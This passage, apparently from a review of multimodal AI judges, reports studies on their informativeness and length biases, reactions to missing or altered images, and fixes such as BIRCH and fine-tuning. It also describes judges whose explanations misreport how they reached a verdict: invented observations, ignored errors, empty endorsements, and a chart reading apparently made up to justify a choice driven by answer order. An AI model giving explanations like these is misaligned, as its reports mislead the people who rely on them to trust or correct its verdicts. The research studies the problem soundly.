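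Length explains part of the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer without adding information, then kept only the pairs whose answers differed by no more than five words. Informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for the 90B model and from 60.2 to 36.7 for the 34B model. The researchers conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because padding can make an answer worse as well as longer, but it does show that a large bias remains between answers of nearly equal length.

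The exact figures also depend on the reference verdicts. The researchers corrected human labels they considered wrong, such as a preference for an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture that clearly had more. A correction like this moves the pair into the group where the more detailed answer is the wrong choice, and a judge that chose that answer is now counted as wrong instead of right. The correction may be justified, but it raises the measured bias.

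### Removing the image

The same study tested how much judges gain from seeing the image at all. The researchers ran each judge with and without the image and compared its accuracy:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | Loss (points) | Loss on VL-RewardBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 65.48% | −0.13 | 1.88 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 53.32% | 2.89 | 2.13 |
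| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | −1.01 | 2.52 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.54 |

The 8B and 90B models judged equally well on MLLM-as-a-Judge when given the image. Without it, the 90B model's accuracy fell by 2.82 points and the 8B model's did not fall. That suggests the larger model made somewhat more use of the image, and the results on VL-RewardBench are consistent with this. But the 13B model lost as much accuracy as the 90B model on MLLM-as-a-Judge, while the 34B model did slightly better without the image, so size alone does not explain the pattern. The standard error of each accuracy figure is about half a point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and about 1.4 points on the much smaller VL-RewardBench.

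The image can affect verdicts even when removing it lowers overall accuracy only slightly. Without the image, informativeness bias rose by up to 18.6 points. If a judge's bias rose by that much while its overall accuracy stayed the same, its accuracy must have risen about 6 points on the pairs where detail helps and fallen almost 13 on the 32% of pairs where detail misleads. The two changes cancel out because pairs where detail helps are more than twice as common. In line with this, the image improved accuracy more where detail misleads than where it helps.

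### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The researchers' remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge correct each answer against the image before choosing. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the image does not show which model it is, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it cannot confirm the model. The judge then merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, and compares the original answers with it.

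A simpler method is to have the judge answer the question itself and use its own answer as the reference. This reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59.0 to 48.9 points, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge began rejecting correct details, such as the position of a road sign, because its own answer did not mention them. An anchor built from both answers avoids this problem because it covers the details in each.

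| Judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Ordinary judging | BIRCH | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19% | 63.11% | 3.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 71.17% | 5.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 59.48% | 3.27 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 61.54% | 2.59 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% | 75.12% | 9.84 |
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 75.78% | 9.33 |

With BIRCH, the 90B model led the 8B model by about 4 points, whereas it had no such lead under ordinary judging. The larger model could apparently check images better but had not been using that ability. Strength mattered more than size, however, since the 34B model gained the least. Weak models also write worse anchors. GPT-5 rated Gemini-2.5-Flash's anchors 4.4 for correctness and LLaVA-1.5-13B's only 3.7, compared with averages of about 3.1 and 3.2 for the original answers.

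*MJ1* (2026), which proposes another method of checking answers against images, argues that multimodal judges are limited by how they process visual evidence, not by model scale. BIRCH supports the point about processing, because changing the procedure improved every judge, and the 8B model with BIRCH outperformed the 90B model without it. But scale still mattered, because the 90B model gained more from the same procedure than the 8B model did.

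BIRCH requires one extra pass, which raised the 8B model's time per pair from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds on one graphics processor. Even with BIRCH, the 90B model was right on only 50.7% of the pairs where detail misleads, and the 8B model on 46.2%. In one failure, an answer gave 5.2 million where the correct figure was 5,200 million, and the judge copied the mistake into the anchor.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

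Extra detail can mislead a judge even when it sees only one answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 judges to accept or reject 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about images. Each answer appeared once alone and once with a short explanation supporting it. The explanations were ordinary justifications written by GPT-5.4 mini. Each cell below shows the share of answers that the judge rejected, first without the explanation and then with it:

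| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7%, 27.1% | 60.7%, 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6%, 17.7% | 20.7%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8%, 26.0% | 27.4%, 9.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.4%, 38.5% | 46.3%, 35.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.9%, 21.9% | 28.6%, 10.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.6%, 30.2% | 33.3%, 17.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7%, 10.4% | 19.0%, 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3%, 28.4% | 22.6%, 12.0% |

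In each family, adding explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers least for the largest model. For Qwen3-VL, the rejection rate fell by 39.6 points at 2B, 22.9 at 8B and 17.8 at 32B. However, the 2B model started from a higher rate because, without explanations, it rejected most correct answers as well as most wrong ones. With explanations, the 2B and 32B models rejected nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the 2B model also rejected far more correct ones.

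Explanations mainly made judges more willing to accept any answer. Across the 14 judges, the rejection rate fell by 12.7 points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for correct ones when explanations were included. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's threshold for accepting answers from its ability to tell right from wrong. The threshold clearly shifted towards acceptance, while the average ability did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would probably miss the problem.

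Adding explanations with no details specific to the question or image made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so the extra text alone did not cause the shift. This fits the finding that informativeness bias remains when answers are made equally long.

### Nine changes to the judge's input

The informativeness study removes the image and measures accuracy, while the MM-JudgeBias benchmark alters a judge's input in nine ways and measures how its scores change. Lee and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and an answer. Human reviewers checked that the questions could not be answered without the image. One of the nine tests uses a separate set of text-only questions. Judges score each answer from 1 to 10 before and after the input is altered.

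Five of the changes should lower the score, because the judge loses information it needs or the parts no longer match:

- a black image replaces the original;
- an empty question replaces the original;
- both the image and the question disappear;
- an unrelated question replaces the original;
- an unrelated image replaces the original.

The other four should leave the score almost the same:

- the question gains a detailed description of the image;
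- a text-only question gains an irrelevant image;
- the image changes in appearance but not in meaning, for example in brightness or orientation;
- the image gains a text overlay with the question or a keyword.

Let *y* be the original score and *ŷ* the score after the change. For the first five changes, the benchmark uses Bias-Deviation, the fall in the score as a fraction of the largest possible fall:

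Bias-Deviation = average of max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1), for answers with *y* above 1

For the other four, it uses Bias-Conformity, which measures how little the score moves in either direction:

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*)

Higher values are better for both Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity. If a judge lowers its score from 8 to 7, Bias-Deviation is 1/7, or 0.14, and Bias-Conformity is 0.86. The same one-point drop therefore counts as a poor response to a black image but a fairly good response to a harmless change in brightness.

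The overall score is the average of all nine results and has a high baseline. Without using the image, a judge that gave 1 to answers paired with an unrelated question, but otherwise never changed its score, would get 0 on four tests and 1 on five, for an overall score of 0.556.

### Larger judges on MM-JudgeBias

The benchmark includes two pairs of models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and an 8B and a 30B-A3B model from the Qwen3-VL family. Each cell gives the smaller model's result and then the larger one's:

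| Change | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | LLaVA-Critic, 7B and 72B | Qwen3-VL-Instruct, 8B and 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score should fall (Bias-Deviation)* | | | |
| Black image | 0.141, 0.082 | 0.238, 0.147 | 0.336, 0.237 |
| Empty question | 0.188, 0.158 | 0.266, 0.121 | 0.266, 0.174 |
| No image or question | 0.194, 0.223 | 0.420, 0.373 | 0.913, 0.642 |
| Unrelated question | 0.991, 0.989 | 0.958, 0.989 | 1.000, 0.988 |
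| Unrelated image | 0.277, 0.208 | 0.452, 0.250 | 0.622, 0.648 |
| *Score should stay the same (Bias-Conformity)* | | | |
| Description added | 0.735, 0.822 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.803, 0.840 |
| Irrelevant image added | 0.815, 0.903 | 0.929, 0.974 | 0.952, 0.837 |
| Appearance changed | 0.739, 0.855 | 0.869, 0.931 | 0.870, 0.854 |
| Text overlaid | 0.767, 0.853 | 0.864, 0.942 | 0.880, 0.883 |
| **Overall** | **0.539, 0.566** | **0.647, 0.628** | **0.738, 0.678** |

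Qwen2.5-VL shows the same trade-off between steadiness and sensitivity as LLaVA-Critic. Both 72B models were steadier than their 7B counterparts under all four harmless changes but reacted less when the image was black or unrelated. Qwen2.5-VL gained more steadiness than it lost sensitivity, and its overall score rose slightly, while LLaVA-Critic's loss of sensitivity outweighed its gain in steadiness. At both sizes, Qwen2.5-VL scored close to 0.556, the score of the hypothetical judge that never uses the image.

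The Qwen3-VL comparison is weaker evidence about size because the 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts. That model was less sensitive to a black image than the 8B model, and it was not consistently steadier.

The pattern is different for smaller increases in size. InternVL3.5-14B reacted more strongly than the 8B model to an unrelated image (0.464 against 0.289) and to a black one (0.137 against 0.099), though the two were about equally steady. Its overall score was 0.596, against 0.555. Larger judges are therefore not always less sensitive to the image, and Lee and colleagues conclude that reliability does not rise consistently with scale.

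In one example of a weak response by a judge, the model being graded had to add figures from a 1970s financial report and compare the sum with the stated budget. The researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the image as unrelated but treated the mismatch as unimportant, and graded the arithmetic without the report that contained the numbers.

Requiring a score may make some judges look worse than they are, because they cannot reply that an answer is impossible to grade. When "N/A" was allowed, Qwen3-VL-8B in its reasoning mode used it in 95.6% of cases with neither image nor question, and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 20.1%. With a black image, the rates were only 16.1% and 4.9%. The lack of an "N/A" option therefore explains little of the judges' weak response to a missing image.

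Tests that subtly edit an image have another problem, because the judge may not notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false statement about them became true, then checked whether the verdict changed. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 0.00 on this test. Yet with the original images it always rated correct reasoning above a version containing a visual error, so it must have been using the images. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend reporting both tests together. A black image is much harder to miss than a small edit, so a failure to notice the change is a less likely explanation for the low scores on MM-JudgeBias.

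### Steadiness and the spread of scores

A judge's scores can be steady because the judge is unaffected by irrelevant changes, or because it gives most answers similar scores. A judge that gives every answer a 7 has a perfect Bias-Conformity of 1 and a Bias-Deviation of 0. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how much each judge's scores vary between samples. The variance was 4.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.3 for the 72B model, and 6.1 for LLaVA-Critic at 7B and 2.6 at 72B.

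By a rough estimate, the narrower spread of scores would account for about 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's gain in average steadiness, about 60% of LLaVA-Critic's, and much of the weaker reaction to a black image. This estimate assumes that a judge's reactions to harmless changes shrink in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores. That assumption may be wrong, and the 72B models can certainly use the low end of the scale, since both cut their scores almost to the minimum for an unrelated question.

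Random variation may also explain some of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's apparent reaction to harmless changes. Its scores had a variance of 1.7 between repeated runs of the test, compared with 0.6 for the 72B model. Random variation cannot explain the difference between the LLaVA-Critic models, whose variance between runs was 0.0 at both sizes.

A judge can be steady without having a narrow spread of scores. Gemini-3-Pro, which reasons before scoring, had a variance of 9.3 between samples and an average Bias-Conformity of 0.93. It also reduced its scores by 91.2% of the possible amount when the image was black, compared with 8.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

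## Factual checks that do not match the image

Judges usually explain their verdicts, often with a factual check, which is a statement that the judge verified a claim against the image, such as that a caption's figures match the chart. Users read these checks to decide whether to trust a verdict, and developers train critic models to write them. A factual check is unfaithful if the image does not support it or the verdict does not follow from it.

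### Invented observations, ignored errors and empty endorsements

A factual check can be unfaithful in three ways:

- In an invented observation, the judge reports seeing something that the image does not show. In the French version of the dog and bench example from Laskar and colleagues, the judge praised an answer for identifying an inscription that does not exist.
- In an ignored error, the judge notes a mistake correctly but does not let it affect the verdict. The judge that recognised the elephant picture as unrelated and graded the budget arithmetic anyway did something similar.
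- In an empty endorsement, the judge approves a claim without checking it. In one reply that Laskar and colleagues published in *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges*, Qwen2-VL-2B called an answer factual because it gave a detailed breakdown of the data. Detail is no evidence of accuracy, and the explanation compared no figure with the chart.

A misreading is different from an unfaithful check. If a judge reads a blurred 3 as an 8 and rejects an answer of 3, its statement is false, but it reflects what the model extracted from the image, and the verdict follows from it. A sharper image or a better vision encoder could fix this error, whereas an unfaithful check can come from a model that reads the same image correctly. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) further distinguishes errors in seeing from errors caused by missing knowledge.

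A single explanation rarely shows which of these happened. Suppose a caption gives a sales figure of 80, the chart shows 30, and the judge writes that the caption matches the chart. Three tests can help:

| Test | If the judge misread the chart | If the check was unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the figure without showing the caption | It answers 80 | It may answer 30 |
| Change the caption's figure to 50 | It rejects the caption | It may say that 50 matches too |
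| Replace the chart with a black image | It stops confirming the figure | It may still confirm the figure |

The direct question draws the model's attention to one detail. As in the park-name example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a correct answer shows that the model can check that detail but doesn't show that it did so while judging.

Ignored errors are easier to find, because a mistake is identified in the explanation but the verdict favours that answer anyway. The verdict may still be justified, since the other answer could contain a worse mistake.

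### Two explanations of one chart

The hospital-beds example in the chart study illustrates an unfaithful check. According to its title, the chart gives the number of hospital beds in Poland from 2003 to 2018. One caption describes a steady increase to about 200,000 beds in 2016. The other describes a nearly stable number of beds in the United States, falling from 250,000 to 246,000.

LLaVA-Critic-7B chose the caption about an increase when it came first. Its explanation was that the chart supported an increase and not a stable trend. When Laskar and colleagues swapped the order of the captions, the judge chose the other one, about the United States. Its explanation was now that the chart supported a stable trend and not a steady increase.

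The two explanations contradict each other, so at least one is false. The explanation after the swap is wrong about the country, because it repeats "in the United States" as a correct detail although the title names Poland. Misreading the trend is unlikely to have caused the contradiction, since a judge that misread the line should make the same mistake in both orders. Random variation remains possible, and ruling it out would require several repetitions in each order rather than one pair of replies.

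In both replies the verdict came before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. The judge may have picked the first caption because it came first, then produced a reading of the chart to support that choice.

It is not clear how common such contradictions are. A judge may justify a changed preference by citing clarity or relevance, without contradicting itself about the chart. Qwen2-VL's flip rate halved between 2B and 7B, so the larger model had fewer chances to contradict itself, but the chart study does not measure how often either model did.

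Another reply from LLaVA-Critic-7B probably contains a mislabeled verdict rather than an ignored error. The question compared how many broadband and dial-up users get news online. The judge correctly objected that answer B gave dial-up users the broadband figure of 41% instead of 23%, yet its verdict for factual correctness named B. In a closing paragraph outside the JSON, it preferred A on both criteria. It apparently used the verdict field to name the answer it was discussing. A program that reads only that field would record a wrong verdict after a correct check, so researchers need to exclude these replies before counting ignored errors.

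### Factual correctness and informativeness by size

*Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges* reports results for factual correctness and informativeness separately on OpenCQA. A judge can often pick the more informative answer by comparing the two texts, but it needs the chart to pick the factually correct one. If small judges skip factual checks or do them badly, they should trail large judges by more on factual correctness than on informativeness.

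| Judge | Agreement, factual correctness | Agreement, informativeness | Error distance, factual correctness | Error distance, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 29.14% | 69.93% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| ChartJudge-2B | 57.70% | 74.99% | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (3.8B) | 29.66% | 64.34% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 57.13% | 76.63% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.11% | 73.37% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
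| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 69.65% | 83.90% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Qwen2-VL gained 31.0 points of agreement on factual correctness from 2B to 7B, but only 3.4 on informativeness. Format errors are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should lower agreement on both criteria by a similar amount.

Tied verdicts are a more plausible explanation, because only an exact match with the reference verdict counted as agreement. Two accurate answers should tie on factual correctness, but one will usually be more informative. Suppose 40% of the reference verdicts on factual correctness are ties. A judge that never declares a tie can agree on at most 60% of pairs. If it is right on half of those, it scores 30%, close to the 2B model's result. A larger judge could beat this score by reading charts better or simply by declaring more ties.

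Laskar and colleagues do not report how many reference verdicts were ties, so this explanation remains untested. In the data they used to train ChartJudge-2B on two criteria, the correct verdict was a tie for 268 of 1,062 pairs. Other models wrote and judged those answers, but ties seem common enough to matter.

Pointwise grading avoids the problem because it has no ties. Under pointwise grading, the larger Qwen2-VL model's error distance was 25% lower than the smaller model's on factual correctness and 7% lower on informativeness. The improvement was still greater on facts, but by a much smaller margin than the pairwise results suggest. Phi-3.5-Vision's pairwise agreement on facts was nearly as low as Qwen2-VL-2B's, yet it scored the facts in single answers more accurately than Qwen2-VL-7B did, so an inability to read charts is very unlikely to explain its trouble with pairs.

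ChartJudge-2B, the fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-2B, shows the reverse. Its pairwise agreement on facts almost doubled, but its error distance on facts rose from 1.19 to 2.15. A judge can therefore improve greatly on the pairwise test without getting better at scoring facts.

The extra gain on facts is also absent on another task. For the VisText captions that describe a chart's construction, Laskar and colleagues measured how far each judge's scores were from those of LLaVA-Critic-70B. From the smaller Qwen2-VL model to the larger, this distance fell by about three quarters on both factual correctness (2.6 to 0.7) and informativeness (1.6 to 0.4).

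The reference scores are uncertain. When two people rated 100 answers and captions in the chart study, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81. Many of the distances in the table are no larger than these. Agreement on factual correctness is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because a judge can reach the right verdict and support it with an invented observation.

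### Scores and cited evidence in small judges

Of these studies, only *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) relates judges' explanations directly to model size. The researchers collected 173,810 descriptions of fictional characters and used an image generator to make a portrait for each one. The generator often left out or changed details, so some portraits matched their descriptions much better than others. Six open judges scored each match from 0 to 100 and explained the score in fewer than 40 words.

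A program measured how much evidence each explanation cited. It extracted phrases such as "long silver hair" from the description, gave distinctive phrases more weight, and searched the explanation for text with a similar meaning. If a word such as "missing" or "not" came shortly before the match, the program counted the phrase as negative evidence. The Bluffing Coefficient combines these results:

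Bluffing Coefficient = score / 100 − positive recall + negative recall

Positive recall is the weighted share of the description's phrases that the explanation confirms, and negative recall is the share that it reports as missing or wrong. If a judge gives a score of 80 and its explanation confirms 25% of the phrases and reports 5% as missing or wrong, the coefficient is 0.80 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.60.

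Shah and colleagues call an evaluation sycophantic if the score is at least 70 and positive recall is below 30%. "Sycophantic" usually describes telling users what they want to hear, but here it means giving a high score while citing little evidence, like an empty endorsement. They call an evaluation honest criticism if the score is 40 or lower and negative recall is above 10%.

| Judge | Parameters | Mean score | Positive recall | Bluffing Coefficient | Sycophantic evaluations | Honest criticism |
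|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 450M | 88.8 | 0.459 | 0.430 | 22.28% | 0.09% |
| Gemma-3 | 4B | 86.0 | 0.451 | 0.414 | 11.09% | 1.06% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2B | 61.9 | 0.401 | 0.265 | 12.01% | 18.70% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 82.8 | 0.537 | 0.298 | 10.47% | 0.01% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B | 73.7 | 0.549 | 0.212 | 5.98% | 6.41% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 8B | 56.0 | 0.353 | 0.268 | 8.45% | 22.62% |

The sycophancy rate fell steeply as the logarithm of model size increased, with a correlation of −0.96 (p = 0.002). For the Bluffing Coefficient, the correlation was −0.74 and not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

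The stronger correlation depends heavily on LFM2-VL, which is about one-ninth the size of the next smallest model. Among the other five models, the correlation is about −0.71, which is not significant with so few models. The six judges also come from six model families, so size is not the only difference between them. The two 7B models had sycophancy rates of 10.47% and 5.98%, nearly as far apart as any two of the five larger judges.

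A judge's size can matter little in a single case. One published portrait was based on a description of a twelve-foot figure in flowing garments decorated with nature motifs, but it showed a person in modern formal clothes. Qwen2-VL-7B scored the match 100, LFM2-VL 95 and Gemma-3-4B 75. The other three judges, including Phi-3.5-Vision with 4.2 billion parameters, scored it 0. Shah and colleagues chose this example because the judges disagreed so strongly, so it is not typical.

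The Bluffing Coefficient has two weaknesses as a measure of unsupported scores. The descriptions are 150 to 250 words long, so a 40-word explanation can mention only part of one. A judge that gives a fully matching portrait 95 and cites 45% of the phrases gets a coefficient of 0.50, higher than any judge's average in the study. The formula also penalises justified criticism. A judge that scores a bad match 0 and correctly lists 30% of the phrases as missing gets 0.30 instead of zero. Based on the published averages, negative evidence adds about 0.06 to the coefficient of MiniCPM-V, the judge with the most honest criticism, and almost nothing to LFM2-VL's. The sycophancy rate avoids the second problem because it counts only high scores.

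Neither measure can detect an invented observation, because the program compares the explanation with the description and never with the portrait. If the description mentions silver hair but the portrait shows black hair, a judge that reports silver hair in the portrait still gets credit for citing evidence, although it may have copied the detail from the description.

Shah and colleagues set a limit of 0.60 on the ROUGE-L overlap between explanation and description to detect copying, and no judge exceeded it. But a 40-word explanation taken directly from a 150-word description would score only about 0.42 on the standard form of that metric, so the limit could not detect copying in explanations of the requested length.

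Two experts reviewed the classifications of 10,000 evaluations and agreed with each other on 92.0% of them. They worked from the description, the score and the explanation, so their review does not show whether the judges described the portraits accurately.

### Planted errors in leading models

Planting a known error in a correct answer tests factual checking more directly. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3.1-Pro write good answers to 600 questions about images. The model then introduced one error at a time, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador or a 15% increase to a 12% increase. Human reviewers confirmed that 1,253 of the altered answers deserved a lower score. Another 473 answers with harmless changes, such as paraphrases, served as a control.

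Four leading models of early 2026 served as judges. In pointwise grading, Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the score for the altered answer was the same as for the original. In pairwise grading, they counted it as missed if the judge did not choose the original as the better answer. When the judge also saw the original as a reference answer, a perfect score for the altered answer was a miss. The table shows the share of errors each judge missed:

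| Grading method | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, basic prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Pointwise, separate criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Pointwise, with reference answer | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |
| Pairwise, basic prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Pairwise, separate criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

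Even these judges missed about a third or more of the errors when they scored single answers with a basic prompt. Errors in directly visible details, such as objects, colours and positions, were among the hardest to catch in pointwise grading. Showing the judge both versions of an answer helped a lot, probably because the difference between them showed it which detail to check.

The results for harmless changes suggest that the pointwise figures overstate how often the judges detect errors. With the basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score for 58.4% of the answers with planted errors, but also for 56.9% of those with harmless changes. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 55.9% and 52.2%, and for Gemini-3.1-Pro 67.7% and 56.6%. Many of the score changes counted as detecting an error may therefore have been unrelated to the error.

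Khan and colleagues also looked for errors that the Gemini judge named in its explanation but ignored in its score. They asked another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whether each explanation identified any mistake. These cases were more common in pointwise than in pairwise grading, but counting them as detections improved the results only slightly. In most of the missed cases, the explanation did not mention a mistake, so the main problem was a failure to notice or report errors, not a failure to penalise them. The check may even have overcounted the ignored errors, because the second model looked for any mistake and not specifically the planted one.

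The study did not test a series of models of increasing size. The only judge with a published size, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, did about as well as the commercial models in pairwise grading and somewhat worse in pointwise grading with separate criteria or a reference answer. These results show that very large judges still make many of the same mistakes, but not how quickly factual checking improves with size.

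### Stated and internal confidence

A small model may have information about its own errors that does not appear in what it writes. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this with two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in a food photograph from four options. Ferdous used 100 photographs, both undamaged and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage such as blur, glare and darkness.

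The study compares the confidence a model states in words with its internal confidence, the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. It scores each by the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for finding errors. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition and was usually close to useless. Its internal confidence scored above 0.9 on this measure in most of the reported conditions. SmolVLM rarely stated a readable confidence, and its internal confidence was less informative than Qwen2-VL-2B's.

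The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because the models made few mistakes. Qwen2-VL-2B got 99 of the 100 undamaged photographs right, so the score of 0.92 for its internal confidence there depends on a single error. Under severe glare, the model made 13 errors, and internal confidence still scored clearly higher than stated confidence, at 0.91 against 0.69. In the darkest photographs, it made 78 errors, and internal confidence scored slightly lower than stated confidence, at 0.62 against 0.68.

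The results are relevant to judges' explanations, although choosing a dish is a different task from judging. A judge that writes "this matches the chart" also expresses its certainty in words, and a small model may use such phrases whether or not it has grounds for them. For an open judge, a developer could also record the probability of the verdict token. A low probability would flag an uncertain verdict, but this check would miss cases where the image is so poor that the model is confidently wrong.

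Ferdous did not test larger models. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) compared 16 vision-language models on six datasets and found that larger ones consistently estimated their own uncertainty better. It did not examine judging, so it is only indirect evidence that larger judges would write more faithful explanations.

### The gap between 8 and 397 billion parameters

None of these studies tests whether judges with 30 to 70 billion parameters explain their verdicts faithfully. *SycoPhantasy* tests models only up to 8 billion, and the smallest model of known size in *Seeing Isn't Believing* has 397 billion. Qwen3-VL-32B is better than the 2B model at choosing between answers with and without hallucinations, but we cannot tell from its verdicts alone whether its stated reasons are true.

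Laskar and colleagues also apply a text-similarity score to the explanations in MM-JudgeBench. This score compares two texts without using the image, so it cannot measure faithfulness. For example, the two hospital-beds explanations both call the first caption more accurate, state that its trend matches the chart, and dismiss the second caption as unsupported. Their wording is very similar, although they make opposite claims about the same line. They could therefore score highly against each other, while a true explanation in different words would score lower.

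A proper test could use the four dense Qwen3-VL models from 2B to 32B. Researchers would plant errors in answers, collect each judge's verdict and explanation in both orders, and ask the model about the altered detail in a separate prompt. If a model answers the separate question correctly but approves the error as a judge, the cause is probably not a misreading of the image. Comparing the share of approved errors that fit this pattern across the four sizes would show whether larger judges check facts more faithfully or just read images better.

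## Training, reasoning and voting compared with size

Moving from Qwen3-VL-8B to the 32B model raised agreement on M-VL-RewardBench by 6.6 points. A developer whose hardware can't run a model larger than 8B can try to get a similar gain by training the small judge, making it reason before it answers, or combining several verdicts. Some of these methods raise agreement by more, but they often make another error worse.

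### Training a 2B judge on charts

ChartJudge-2B shows the effect of training most directly, because it differs from Qwen2-VL-2B only in its fine-tuning. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges*, Laskar and colleagues used GPT-4V and Phi-3 to write answers about charts. Gemini-1.5-Pro then graded the answers singly or in pairs and explained each grade. It also wrote the questions for the part of the data meant to resemble question answering. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on 9,725 of these judgments for three epochs.

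The test reused the chart study's answers and reference verdicts, which came from other models, so ChartJudge could not score well just by imitating its teacher. The table adds the untrained 7B model for comparison:

| Measure | Qwen2-VL-2B | ChartJudge-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, OpenCQA | 54.0% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| Agreement, VisText L1 captions | 27.2% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Agreement, VisText L2/L3 captions | 3.0% | 52.3% | 70.0% |
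| Error distance, OpenCQA | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Error distance, VisText L1 captions | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Error distance, VisText L2/L3 captions | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Format adherence | 78.9% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy in judging whether answers followed instructions | 13.5% | 36.5% | 87.0% |
| Average of length and position bias (lower is better) | 63.5 | 79.5 | 28.7 |
| Agreement, molecule images | 80.3% | 49.5% | 90.6% |

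On OpenCQA, training closed about 60% of the gap in agreement between the 2B and 7B models. Much of that gain may come from better formatting. Dividing agreement by format adherence gives about 68% for the untrained 2B model and 64% for ChartJudge, so the trained judge may have been no better at choosing between answers when both judges wrote readable verdicts. But a second version of ChartJudge, trained on 2,827 judgments with two criteria each, did improve on this measure. On prompts that named one criterion, it rose from 61% before training to 69% after.

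Training reduced ChartJudge's format errors but apparently increased its bias. Part of the increase could be an artefact, because unreadable replies can keep measured length bias down and ChartJudge writes fewer of them. But the 7B model writes even fewer, and its combined bias is less than half of ChartJudge's. More parameters reduced both format errors and bias.

ChartJudge's scores for single answers also moved further from the reference on two of the three tasks. Laskar and colleagues suggest that it learned to use the five-point scale the way Gemini does, which differs from the way GPT-4o does. In support, they found that ChartJudge tended to rank answers in the same order as larger judges. They recommend it for comparing two models, where the scale doesn't matter.

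The worst result came outside charts, when the judges compared descriptions of molecule images. ChartJudge agreed with GPT-4o on 49.5% of about 3,000 pairs, while the untrained 2B model had agreed on 80.3%. Laskar and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and they propose a short round of further training for each new field. A developer would therefore need new judgments from a strong model whenever the material changes.

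Training a model on only one task, either comparing pairs of answers or scoring single answers, also left it unable to do the other. Averaging the weights of the two specialised models gave the best pairwise results of all the variants, so the two skills do not seem to conflict.

### Broader training data

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned a newer and larger judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, on more varied material, the M-MM-RewardBench preference pairs in 25 languages. These pairs have no written reasons, so the model learned only to name the winner. On M-VL-RewardBench, it scored 14 points higher than the original model did when giving only a verdict, and 10 points higher than the original model did when also writing an explanation.

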